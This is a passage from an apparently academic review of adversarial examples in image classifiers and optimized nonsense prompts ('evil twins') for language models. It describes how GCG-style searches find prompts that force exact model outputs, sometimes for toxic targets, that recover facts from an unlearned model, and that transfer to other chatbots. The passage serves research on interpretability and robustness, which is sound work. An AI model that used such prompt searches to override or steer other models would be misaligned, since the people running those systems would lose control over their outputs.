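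A forecasting test would miss this illusion if the references and the test items came from the same collection. Someone who had seen the Quora examples for neuron 221 might predict its response to other Quora questions well but do badly on Wikipedia text. The Tübingen experiments took both their references and their test photographs from ImageNet, so they could not detect a similar problem in image classifiers. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested looking for one there but did not do so.

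The same concern applies to automated interpretation scores for language model features, which usually rely on examples from a text collection. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), EleutherAI's Delphi system made this scoring about 150 times cheaper than OpenAI's original method by using a simpler detection task and open-source models. The lower cost makes it easier for researchers to follow Bolukbasi and colleagues' advice to test each description on several text collections.

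## Adversarial images as evidence about the training data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. Finding one is a form of input optimization. The search starts from a photograph x, the score s is high when the network favors a wrong class, and a hard limit on the size of the change takes the place of the regularizer:

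`x* = argmax s(z), with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε`

The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes gradient steps and moves the image back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it.

Adversarial changes to an image can be tiny. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 95.25 percent of the unaltered test images correctly, but none of them after an attack with ε = 0.5. Each image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, so a change of that size, spread evenly, alters each value by about 0.009.

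Before 2019, researchers mostly saw these errors as accidents of the model, caused by chance patterns in the training sample or the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Ilyas and colleagues argued that many of them involve real regularities in the data that help classify ordinary photographs but are invisible to people. If so, a change that looks like noise can be evidence about the training data.

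### Useful features that a small change can flip

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

`E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ`, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst change δ that the limit allows:

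`E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ`, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but cannot meet the second, even with γ = 0.

For example, suppose f measures an image's position along a direction in which images have a standard deviation of σ. Scaling f to a variance of 1 means dividing by σ, so changing the image by ε can shift f by up to ε/σ. Suppose also that f's correlation with the label is 0.8 and ε is 0.5. If σ = 2, the worst-case correlation is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55, and the feature is robust. If σ = 0.2, it is 0.8 − 2.5 = −1.7, so the feature points to the wrong class. The two features are equally useful on ordinary images, so ordinary training does not favor the robust one.

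### Training on the wrong labels

To test whether attacks exploit useful features, the researchers trained a classifier on images that all seemed to have the wrong label.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labeled photographs.
2. They altered each training photograph until this classifier assigned it to the next class in the list, and relabeled it with that class. Dogs, for instance, became "frogs".
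3. They trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
4. They tested the new classifier on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

To a person, every image labeled "frog" in the new training set looks like a dog. A classifier that relied on what people see would label dogs as frogs and frogs as horses, and would get almost every test image wrong. In another version, the researchers chose each new label at random, so the visible content gave no information about the label.

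| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet (nine groups of animals) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

On CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right 10 percent of the time, the classifier trained on shifted labels gave the correct class for 43.7 percent of clean images and the shifted class for only 16.2 percent. The invisible changes therefore influenced it more than the visible objects did. In a control experiment, the altered images were made with a classifier trained to resist attacks. A classifier trained on those images gave the correct class 5.8 percent of the time and the shifted class 65.5 percent of the time.

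This success points to the statistics of the data, because a quirk of the first classifier would not have helped the new one. Suppose the first classifier treated a pattern of pixels as a sign of a frog, although the pattern is no more common in photographs of frogs than in others. The new classifier could learn that the pattern predicts the label "frog" in its own training set, but this would not help it classify clean photographs.

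The version with random labels is weaker evidence because even a small change can add a faint trace of a visible feature, and a classifier can learn from that trace if nothing else predicts the label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88 percent accuracy. With shifted labels, the visible features point strongly to the wrong class, so such traces are a much less likely explanation.

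In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019), a classifier trained on unaltered photographs that were all mislabeled also did well on the original test set. Wallace concluded that the original experiment with adversarial images is a special case of learning from a model's errors. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that errors can carry real information. A classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass as a frog, and a second classifier trained on that label can learn the same association, which is often correct. The second classifier gets its knowledge from the first rather than directly from the photographs, but that knowledge has to be true of clean photographs to help on the test.

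The account also explains transfer, in which an attack made for one network fools another. Networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same brittle regularities. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make images with shifted labels, then trained five architectures on them. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that did better on clean photographs.

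### Attacks without a useful signal

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a different search finds attacks with no such signal. The article was part of a discussion of the original paper in the online journal *Distill*. Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design as the target network f. The search then minimized

`L(f, z, t) + average of L(fᵢ, z, y)`

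where L is the classification error, t the wrong class, y the correct class and fᵢ one of the ten extra networks. The altered image z therefore had to fool f while the others still classified it correctly. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels on CIFAR-10. One pair of attacks limited the change to each pixel value, and the other limited the total size of the change.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | Retrained classifier, correct class | Retrained classifier, shifted class |
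|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limit per pixel value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, limit on total size | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total size | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attacks fooled the target almost every time but rarely transferred to other networks, and a new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful about the wrong class t. They may still contain information about the correct class y, since the second term of the formula rewards changes that make the other networks more likely to classify the image as y.

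Nakkiran also built a task in which the data have no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value. But after a ResNet-18 had trained on 10,000 images until it memorized the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after a single pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from overfitting.

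Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. For every robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that has the same values on all natural images and differs only just outside that set. The existence of such features is therefore not evidence about any particular dataset. This objection is sound, so the case for data statistics depends on the retraining experiment.

The original team replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples, not all, come from regularities that help with classification, so repairing a model's accidental faults would not remove the vulnerability entirely. They also saw the new attacks as support for their account of transfer, because the attacks that did not transfer between models also did not produce images that a new model could learn from.

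Both sides were right about the attacks they had made. For interpreting optimized inputs, it matters more that two searches on the same network, with the same limit, can return changes that look equally meaningless to people even though only one reflects the data. Whether adversarial images reflect the data, as Nakkiran put it, "depends on how you find them". *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps this distinction and calls attacks that do not directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

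### Do other training tasks use the same signal?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful only to classifiers. They used a second kind of altered training set from the 2019 study. Each image starts as a random photograph, and the search changes it until an ordinary classifier's internal responses match those for a photograph of the labeled class. They trained networks on these images without labels, either by matching different versions of the same image, by filling in hidden patches, or by removing noise. They then trained a simple classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by that of the same method with ordinary photographs.

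On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio across these methods and ordinary classifier training was 0.307, compared with 0.791 for images made with a robust classifier. Attacks also transferred well between classifiers with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained on different tasks, even when they shared an architecture. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

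The evidence on transfer is the stronger part of their argument. The low ratio is partly to be expected, because the visible content of the images has nothing to do with their labels. Nothing in training without labels makes a network favor a faint pattern over a plainly visible object. The pattern may still be a real regularity that connects photographs with their classes, which is all the 2019 experiment required.

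More recent work looks at how common these features are and whether they always help. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and argues that non-robust features, which can be useful on average, mislead the ordinary networks on these images.

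### Recognizable images from robust classifiers

Adversarial training makes a classifier robust by attacking it throughout training. For each batch of photographs, the program searches for the small changes that increase the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images:

`minimize over weights: E[max over δ of L(x + δ, y)]`

In the 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, the robust ResNet-50 classified 70.9 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attacks with ε = 0.5, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 95.25 to 90.83 percent.

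In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) maximized the activation of single units in the layer before the output, without a regularizer. In ordinary networks, this usually produced meaningless patterns or an image much like the starting one. In robust networks, it produced recognizable features, and a unit's pictures showed the same concept whether the search started from noise or from different photographs. The test photographs that activated the unit most also showed that concept.

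The researchers also searched for an image that made a network's internal responses match its responses to a target photograph. With an ordinary network, the search could match the responses almost perfectly while the image still looked like its starting point. With a robust network, the image came to resemble the target, even when the target belonged to a class absent from the network's training data. A close match was possible only if the search could change the starting image much more than images were changed during training.

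Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same property to generate pictures by maximizing a class score. The robust classifier was only 45 percent accurate on ImageNet, yet its pictures had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The Inception Score is higher when another network classifies the images confidently. The robust classifier did much worse than BigGAN on a measure of how closely the pictures as a whole resemble real photographs, scoring 36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that its Inception Score is high because the pictures are adversarial examples that transfer to the network used to compute the score.

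This search also used some information about the data that did not come from the classifier. Each search started from a random blur with the average colors and pixel correlations of photographs of the chosen class, and could move only a limited distance from there. Engstrom and colleagues' experiments that started from noise are therefore better evidence that the recognizable content comes from the network.

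### A repaired model or a relocated prior

One explanation of these pictures is that ordinary networks have a flaw that regularizers had only been compensating for. Another, which Engstrom and colleagues favor, is that adversarial training moves the prior from the search into the weights. They describe robustness as a prior on what a network learns, since the researcher chooses changes that people ignore and trains the network to ignore them too.

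A simple case from the theory of Ilyas and colleagues helps to compare the explanations. Images of two classes follow bell curves centered on μ and −μ, and their pixels vary independently. Ordinary training gives each pixel a weight equal to its μ divided by its variance v. Adversarial training does the same with a larger variance:

`v′ = v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)`

where λ falls as the attacks grow stronger. Suppose there are two pixels, with μ = (1, 0.2) and variances of 1 and 0.01, and let λ = 1.

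| Training | Weight of first pixel | Weight of second pixel | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 20 | 98.7% |
| Adversarial | 0.38 | 0.18 | 86.3% |

As in the first section's two-pixel example, a search with a penalty of half the sum of the squared pixel values returns an image whose pixel values are the classifier's weights. The ordinary classifier's image is almost entirely the second pixel, where the classes barely differ to the eye. The robust classifier's image looks much more like the actual difference between the classes.

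A regularizer can produce the same picture from the ordinary classifier. If the search penalizes the second pixel about 42 times as heavily as the first, it returns (1, 0.47), which has the same proportions as (0.38, 0.18). The picture is accurate for the robust classifier, which relies mainly on the first pixel, but misleading for the ordinary classifier, which relies mainly on the second. Ilyas and colleagues made this point about interpretability in general, warning that priors imposed on explanations hide features that ordinary networks use.

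In this example, the ordinary classifier has no flaw, and adversarial training lowers accuracy because it discards a real signal. Nakkiran's black and white squares are the opposite case, where the robust classifier loses no accuracy. Photographs probably involve both situations. The retraining experiment shows that ordinary networks use real signals that people can't see, which supports the idea of a relocated prior, while Nakkiran's attacks show that the networks also have faults unrelated to any useful signal. The lower accuracy of robust networks on clean photographs is consistent with the loss of a real signal, but adversarial training is also harder to do well, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure that loss.

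A readable image optimized against a robust network is therefore good evidence about that network, but weak evidence about an ordinary network trained on the same photographs.

### Features that share directions

Work from 2025 and 2026 investigates whether adversarial examples arise from how networks store features. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if some of the features' directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, in which one feature slightly changes the reading of another.

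Suppose a network has to classify inputs by which of four classes has the most evidence, but can store only two numbers. It represents A as (1, 0), B as (0, 1), C as (−1, 0) and D as (0, −1). An input with 0.6 of evidence for A and 0.5 for B gives those classes scores of 0.6 and 0.5. Adding 0.15 of evidence for C lowers A's score to 0.45, so the network now outputs B, although A still has the most evidence.

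Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks on tasks of this kind. They proved that, for a limited total change, the best way to turn A into B alters each input in proportion to

`v · (w_B − w_A)`

where v is the direction that stores the input, and w_A and w_B are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The attacks that PGD found closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

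In the four-class example, the formula raises B and C and lowers A and D by equal amounts. So part of the attack is real evidence for B, which could explain why a new classifier can learn from such images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) interpret the 2019 retraining result similarly, though they did not repeat the experiment.

The new account also explains transfer differently. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the training inputs were correlated. Attacks transferred between separately trained networks 5 percent of the time when inputs were uncorrelated, 33 percent when they were correlated in pairs, and 98 percent when correlations linked all the classes. Transfer increased because stronger correlations led the networks to arrange their features more similarly. In this account, transfer still reflects the statistics of the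 data, but it does not require an invisible pattern in the images that predicts the class.

The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the researchers reduced the layer before the output to two dimensions, but 0.16 with ten. The two-dimensional network was only 58.7 percent accurate on clean images, so it is a poor model of networks in normal use. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

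If superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis found this in toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. In ResNet-18 networks they could only measure superposition indirectly, by how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activations. Reconstruction was better for more robust networks, which suggests less overlap but could have other causes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used a different measure and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features when the task was hard for the network's size, but could increase it when the task was easy. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unclear how common this mechanism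 is in ordinary deep networks.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this work with the older account. Its adversarially trained networks dropped non-robust features that raised the error under attack and interfered heavily with other features. If adversarially trained image classifiers also drop such features, their optimized images are easier to read partly because the classifiers represent fewer of the regularities in their training photographs.

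## Nonsense prompts that do the work of ordinary ones

A prompt can look as meaningless as an adversarial change to a photograph and still work like a normal request. Melamed and colleagues took requests such as "Describe the star formation process" and searched for other prompts that would make a language model respond the same way. Most of the results were unreadable. The one for star formation was a jumble of word fragments, a few Cyrillic letters and the words "of stars". The researchers call such prompts evil twins.

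They measure how well a twin matches the original by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's continuations of the two prompts:

`KL(p*‖p) = E[log P(d|p*) − log P(d|p)]`

Here p* is the original prompt, p is the twin, and the average is over continuations d that the model generates after p*. The divergence is zero only if each continuation has the same probability after both prompts. Suppose a request has three possible answers, and the original prompt gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A twin that gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.03, while one that gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 has a divergence of 0.86.

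To find a twin, the researchers had the model write 100 continuations of the original prompt, then used GCG to search for a prompt that made those continuations as probable as possible. Maximizing their probability also minimizes the estimated divergence, because only the second term of the formula depends on p.

On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, the twin for star formation had a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, guessing the prompt from the 100 continuations, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. With natural logarithms, a typical continuation was about 80 times as probable after the original prompt as after the twin, and about 12 million times as probable as after GPT-4's question. The twin is therefore an imperfect substitute for the original, but a much closer one than GPT-4's sensible paraphrase.

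Across 100 requests, searches that started from GPT-4's guess ended closer to the original than the guess was 92 percent of the time. Penalizing unnatural text made the prompts more readable, but the search without the penalty gave the closer match 70 percent of the time.

*Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi, 2025) gives four examples in which a nonsense prompt made a continuation more probable than the original text did. This is less surprising given that nobody wrote the original text to make that continuation as likely as possible.

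Nonsense prompts may work for several reasons. The model may process them through pathways it does not use for ordinary text, or its output may depend on only a few meaningful words in the prompt. The prompts may also rely on rare tokens that the model learned poorly in training and that produce unusually strong gradients during the search.

### Forcing an exact sentence

Cherepanova and Zou set the stricter task of making the model output a given sentence word for word. They tested 200 harmless targets of each of three kinds and measured how often GCG found a prompt that worked.

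| Model | Wikipedia sentences | News headlines | Office emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

Short targets were much easier. Across all targets, including the toxic ones, the search on Vicuna-7B succeeded for 91 percent of targets with up to 10 tokens but fewer than 20 percent of those with more than 22. Independent errors cannot explain such a steep drop, because if each token had the same chance of being right, a success rate of 91 percent at 10 tokens would fall only to about 81 percent at 22. Prompt length is part of the explanation, because a longer prompt can carry more information about the target. When Cherepanova and Zou lengthened the prompts from 20 to 30 tokens, success on Wikipedia sentences rose from 40 to 67 percent for the smaller Llama model.

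The target also has to be plausible to the model. The search succeeded less than 3 percent of the time when the target was a string of random tokens. Of the three harmless kinds of text, Wikipedia sentences were on average the most predictable for the models, and they were also the easiest to force. But Cherepanova and Zou found no clear relationship between predictability and success for individual sentences.

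An experiment with altered weights supports the same conclusion. Cherepanova and Zou searched for prompts that would make Llama 2 7B state facts from the Harry Potter books, then repeated the search on a copy that other researchers had trained to forget the books. Their success rate fell from 66 to 36 percent. The architecture and search method were the same, so the difference must come from what the model had learned. Prompt searches therefore seem to depend heavily on the statistics of the training data, since they work best for text that training has already made likely.

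The prompts contain traces of those statistics. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often included "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although neither word appeared in the targets, and prompts for headlines sometimes included "news" or "title". On average, only about 2 of a prompt's 20 tokens came from the target sentence, and prompts with more of these tokens were not significantly more successful. Some prompts may therefore work partly by indicating what kind of document the model should continue. Prompts worked similarly in Baker and colleagues' toy networks.

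### Which tokens do the work

The prompts break easily. Removing or replacing a single random token made more than 70 percent of Cherepanova and Zou's successful prompts fail, and removing all the punctuation broke 97 percent. Deleting tokens more systematically gives a clearer picture of whether nearly every token plays a part.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied 208 optimized prompts for Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose training text is public. They took passages from Wikipedia, let the model continue each one, and used GCG to find a 10-token prompt that produced exactly the same continuation. They then deleted tokens one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same. They could shorten 73 percent of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens, so about a fifth of all the tokens were unnecessary. At that rate, deleting one token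 at random should break about 80 percent of prompts, which is roughly consistent with Cherepanova and Zou's result.

The unnecessary tokens are probably an artifact of the optimizer. The researcher fixes the prompt's length in advance, so the search has to fill every position. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar tokens made up 47 percent of the deleted tokens but only 24 percent of those that remained.

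The last token of the prompt was almost always necessary. Most pairs of neighboring tokens inside the prompts never occur in Pythia's training text, but the pairs formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token were about as common as pairs in natural text. For example, one target was a sentence from a film review that followed an opening quotation mark in the original passage. The optimized prompt also ended with a quotation mark, and it contained the word "critics".

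Rakotonirina and colleagues next replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the training text. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The median was 15 substitutes, but the average was 303, because some tokens, which the researchers call fillers, had a very large number. A filler has to be there, but many unrelated tokens would work equally well. Key tokens have few substitutes, and these tend to have related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

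Some replacements changed the continuation sensibly. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one prompt, the continuation changed from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". In such cases, the model clearly uses the meaning of an individual word in a prompt that makes no sense as a whole.

However, the order of the tokens in these prompts also matters. The researchers shuffled the tokens and compared the new continuation with the old one using BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.03 when they shuffled everything and 0.06 when they kept the last token in place. They suggest that shuffling breaks up short sequences that belong together, such as the fragments of a single word.

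Ordinary text responded to these changes in much the same way. The Wikipedia passages averaged 39 tokens, and the researchers could delete 61 percent of those tokens without changing the continuation. The last token again mattered most, and the passages also contained fillers and key tokens. This is good evidence that optimized prompts rely on the model's normal way of processing text. Comparing deletion rates is less informative, because a 39-token passage has more room for redundancy than a 10-token prompt. The share of unnecessary tokens in the optimized prompts also varied between models, from about 4 percent in an instruction-tuned OLMo model to nearly 30 percent in Pythia-12B.

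Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used KL divergence to measure how much removing one token changed a model's output. They tested 17 open models and trained a small one on simple children's stories, using whole words as tokens, which made its prompts easier to interpret. For the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", removing the final full stop gave a divergence of 14.8, removing "Tom" gave 7.7 and removing "played" gave 2.1. In the matching optimized prompt, removing the final full stop gave 16.2 and removing the next most influential word gave only 2.8. In both kinds of prompt, one token typically had a much larger effect than the rest, and the most influential tokens were mainly punctuation and nouns.

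One finding from the original evil-twins study seems to contradict this. Melamed and colleagues replaced each of a prompt's first six tokens in turn with a marker for unknown text. The replacement generally changed the output more for twins than for the original prompts, although the researchers had expected many of the twins' tokens to be irrelevant.

The difference may come from the measurements. Rakotonirina and colleagues checked whether the model's most likely continuation stayed the same. If the probability of that continuation falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the output is the same but the KL divergence rises. Hundreds of ordinary substitutes may also work in place of a filler when the marker for unknown text does not. Fillers therefore contribute less specific information than key tokens, but they can still affect the model's output.

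### Rare tokens and strong gradients

Token frequencies are more even in optimized prompts than in ordinary ones. Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured this with normalized entropy, the entropy of the token frequencies divided by its maximum for that number of different tokens. With four different tokens, it is 1 if all are equally common and 0.68 if one makes up 70 percent of the text and the others 10 percent each. For the model trained on children's stories, normalized entropy was 0.897 for optimized prompts and 0.710 for ordinary ones. For Pythia-1.4B, the values were 0.934 and 0.799. The tokens in optimized prompts were also rarer in both models' training text.

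Melamed and colleagues suggest that the search may favor rare tokens because the models were trained on too few examples of them. Earlier work found that such tokens, sometimes called glitch tokens, can make a model behave strangely. If an under-trained token produces an unusually strong gradient, GCG would be more likely to shortlist it.

This explanation is a conjecture, and the token frequencies alone do not strongly support it. Most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that chose tokens at random would also appear to favor rare ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 tokens make up 90 percent of ordinary text, a random choice from the vocabulary would pick one of those common tokens only 10 percent of the time. GCG chooses partly at random, so in positions where the choice hardly matters, the prompt may keep whatever token the search happened to put there. To show that gradients favor rare tokens,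 researchers would need to compare the optimized prompts with random ones, or measure the gradients of rare and common tokens directly.

GCG uses gradients only to shortlist tokens. An under-trained token with a strong gradient would still have to score at least as well as the other candidates in that round to enter the prompt.

Another experiment from the original evil-twins study suggests that unusual tokens are not necessary. Melamed and colleagues removed every token that did not appear in a collection of English text, about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in Vicuna's vocabulary. The search still found twins that matched the originals about as well as before, so the twins did not need exotic characters to work. This is not a direct test of under-training, because many of the removed tokens are common in other languages or in code.

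### Evidence for a separate pathway

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, make the strongest case that models process machine-made prompts differently. They tested OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, two open models from Meta, on factual questions, such as which continent a place belongs to. They compared three kinds of prompt:

- Human prompts were phrases such as "X belongs to the continent of Y", in which X is the place and Y the answer.
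- Discrete machine prompts had five tokens, which the researchers found with AutoPrompt, an earlier method similar to GCG.
- Continuous machine prompts had five lists of numbers in place of token embeddings, and these did not have to correspond to any real token.

| OPT-1.3b | Human | Discrete | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.8% | 46.1% | 58.0% |
| Perplexity of the prompt | 400 | 30,300 | Not measured |
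| Entropy of the model's output | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

Perplexity is high when a model assigns low probability to the tokens in a text. The discrete prompts were therefore far less probable under the model than the human ones, yet they led to more correct answers and more concentrated predictions.

The accuracy comparison is not quite fair to the human prompts. The search fitted each machine prompt to 1,000 examples of the same kind of fact, so it could also learn which answers were common. One machine prompt for the continent question contained the word "Antarctica", which is a possible answer. If 60 percent of the places in a test were in Antarctica, a prompt that always led to that answer would score 60 percent without retrieving any facts about individual places.

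The researchers also ran both searches on three copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights. The discrete prompts scored 0 percent in nearly all cases, and the continuous ones at best produced the most common answer to a question. This version of the weight randomization test shows that the architecture and the search cannot account for the prompts' success without training. But a random network has learned no facts, so we would expect it to fail even if trained models process both kinds of prompt in the same way. The control is therefore not evidence for a separate pathway.

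The more relevant evidence comes from activations inside the models. For each prompt, Kervadec and colleagues recorded which units in the feed-forward layers were active on more than 20 percent of the examples. They measured the overlap between two prompts by dividing the number of units both activated by the number that at least one activated. If one prompt activates 40 units, another activates 30, and they share 10, the overlap is 10/60, or about 17 percent. Prompts of the same kind overlapped by 33 to 66 percent, and prompts of different kinds by 13 to 26 percent. A simple classifier could also tell the kinds apart using any single layer, even on types of question absent from its training data.

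Some of this difference is expected, because different words activate different units. Human prompts for the same question share vocabulary and grammar with each other but not with machine prompts. Kervadec and colleagues also examined the units most typical of each kind of prompt. In the smaller model, those typical of discrete prompts responded largely to programming terms, but there were only four of them. In the larger model, they responded to more ordinary words. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know how these units help the model reach the right answer.

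The 2025 study by Melamed and colleagues comes closer to testing cause and effect. The researchers first confirmed that optimized and ordinary prompts produce different activations. At each layer, they found the dimensions whose average activation at the last token differed most between the two kinds of prompt. A simple classifier using only a few of these dimensions told the two kinds apart with high accuracy. The same method did little better than chance at separating ordinary prompts from random ones, although random strings also look nothing like normal text. In Cherepanova and Zou's map of the last layer of Llama 2, however, ordinary, optimized and random prompts formed distinct clusters.

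Melamed and colleagues then set the most distinctive dimensions to zero and checked how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. If optimized prompts relied on a pathway of their own, this should change the predicted tokens for them much more than for ordinary prompts. In most layers it affected both about equally, and more than removing random dimensions did. Some models had exceptions, mainly in the first and last layers. *Intriguing properties of language models*, the group's summary from George Washington University, concludes that the evidence does not support a simple dedicated subspace for optimized prompts.

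This result does not rule out every kind of separate pathway, because the test removed only dimensions with different averages, and a pathway could depend on combinations of dimensions with similar averages. But it shows why a difference in activations is weak evidence of a different mechanism. The same applies to the unusual paths that Geirhos and colleagues found for optimized images. The 2024 study of fillers and key tokens, by four researchers, three of whom had also written the 2023 paper on OPT, suggests that optimized prompts arise from the way models process language in general.

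The 2025 study also compared predictions layer by layer. In instruction-tuned models, a twin and its original gave similar predictions in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged again in the last few. They agreed at the end partly because the researchers kept only twins whose outputs were close to those of the originals. The disagreement in the middle layers is more informative because the search did not require it.

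### Transfer and the words that survive

If a nonsense prompt works on several models, a quirk of one model's weights cannot fully explain why. In the original study, Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins optimized on Vicuna-7B to that model and others, then asked GPT-4 whether each response answered the original request. The top rating went to 71 of Vicuna-7B's responses, 75 of Gemini Pro's, 62 of GPT-4's and 36 of Claude 3 Haiku's. Claude 3 Haiku was the only one of the 14 models in the comparison with fewer than half.

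However, each of these searches started from GPT-4's readable guess, and the resulting twin often kept some of the guess's words. The twin for a request about ways to aerate soil still contained "aerate soil". The twin for a request about a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform contained most of the original phrase and had a divergence of only 1.6. Those words alone could be enough for other models to respond correctly to such prompts.

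A second experiment, on Pythia models of different sizes, avoided this problem by starting the optimization from arbitrary tokens. The optimized prompts transferred very well from larger models to smaller ones, and less well in the other direction. Some transfer therefore does not depend on starting from readable text. But the Pythia models share an architecture and saw the same training data in the same order, so the experiment cannot show how well such prompts would transfer to unrelated models.

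Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, studied transfer on questions with clear answers. They began with a readable sentence S, shuffled its words and inserted exclamation marks. A search similar to GCG then maximized

`Σ log P(S | x, t)`

where x is the nonsense string and t is an instruction to reconstruct the original sentence. The sum runs over two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, and over several such instructions. The search therefore directly rewarded strings from which a model could recover the original meaning.

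In one test, the strings described invented facts, such as a product launch by a nonexistent company, so models could not answer from memory. In another, the strings described simple math problems. The questions stayed readable. The researchers tested five models that they had not used in the search, including GPT-4o.

| Text given to the models | Accuracy on invented facts | Accuracy on math problems |
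|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Strings found by the search | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The shuffled text is the most important comparison. The models could answer more than half of the questions about invented facts even when the original words were shuffled. The search then recovered about 59 percent of the accuracy lost to shuffling on invented facts and 44 percent on math problems. It must have added something useful, perhaps cues about how the words belong together, but the shuffled words already contained much of the meaning.

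Duan and colleagues also tried barring the original words and starting without them, and the results were much worse. When they removed single tokens from the finished strings, removing the original words generally changed the model's internal response more than removing the added ones. These results support the idea that models extract keywords from noise, at least when the noise contains the right ones.

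To check whether keywords alone would be enough, the researchers kept only the most influential tokens of the original text, in their original order. Llama 3 70B solved 24 percent of the math problems when given shortened texts with 70 percent of the tokens, compared with 75 percent when given the searched strings. But deleting tokens can remove facts needed to solve a problem. In the published example, about the arms of starfish, the shortened text lost the number 14, while the searched string kept every number. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the strings carry information beyond their recognizable words.

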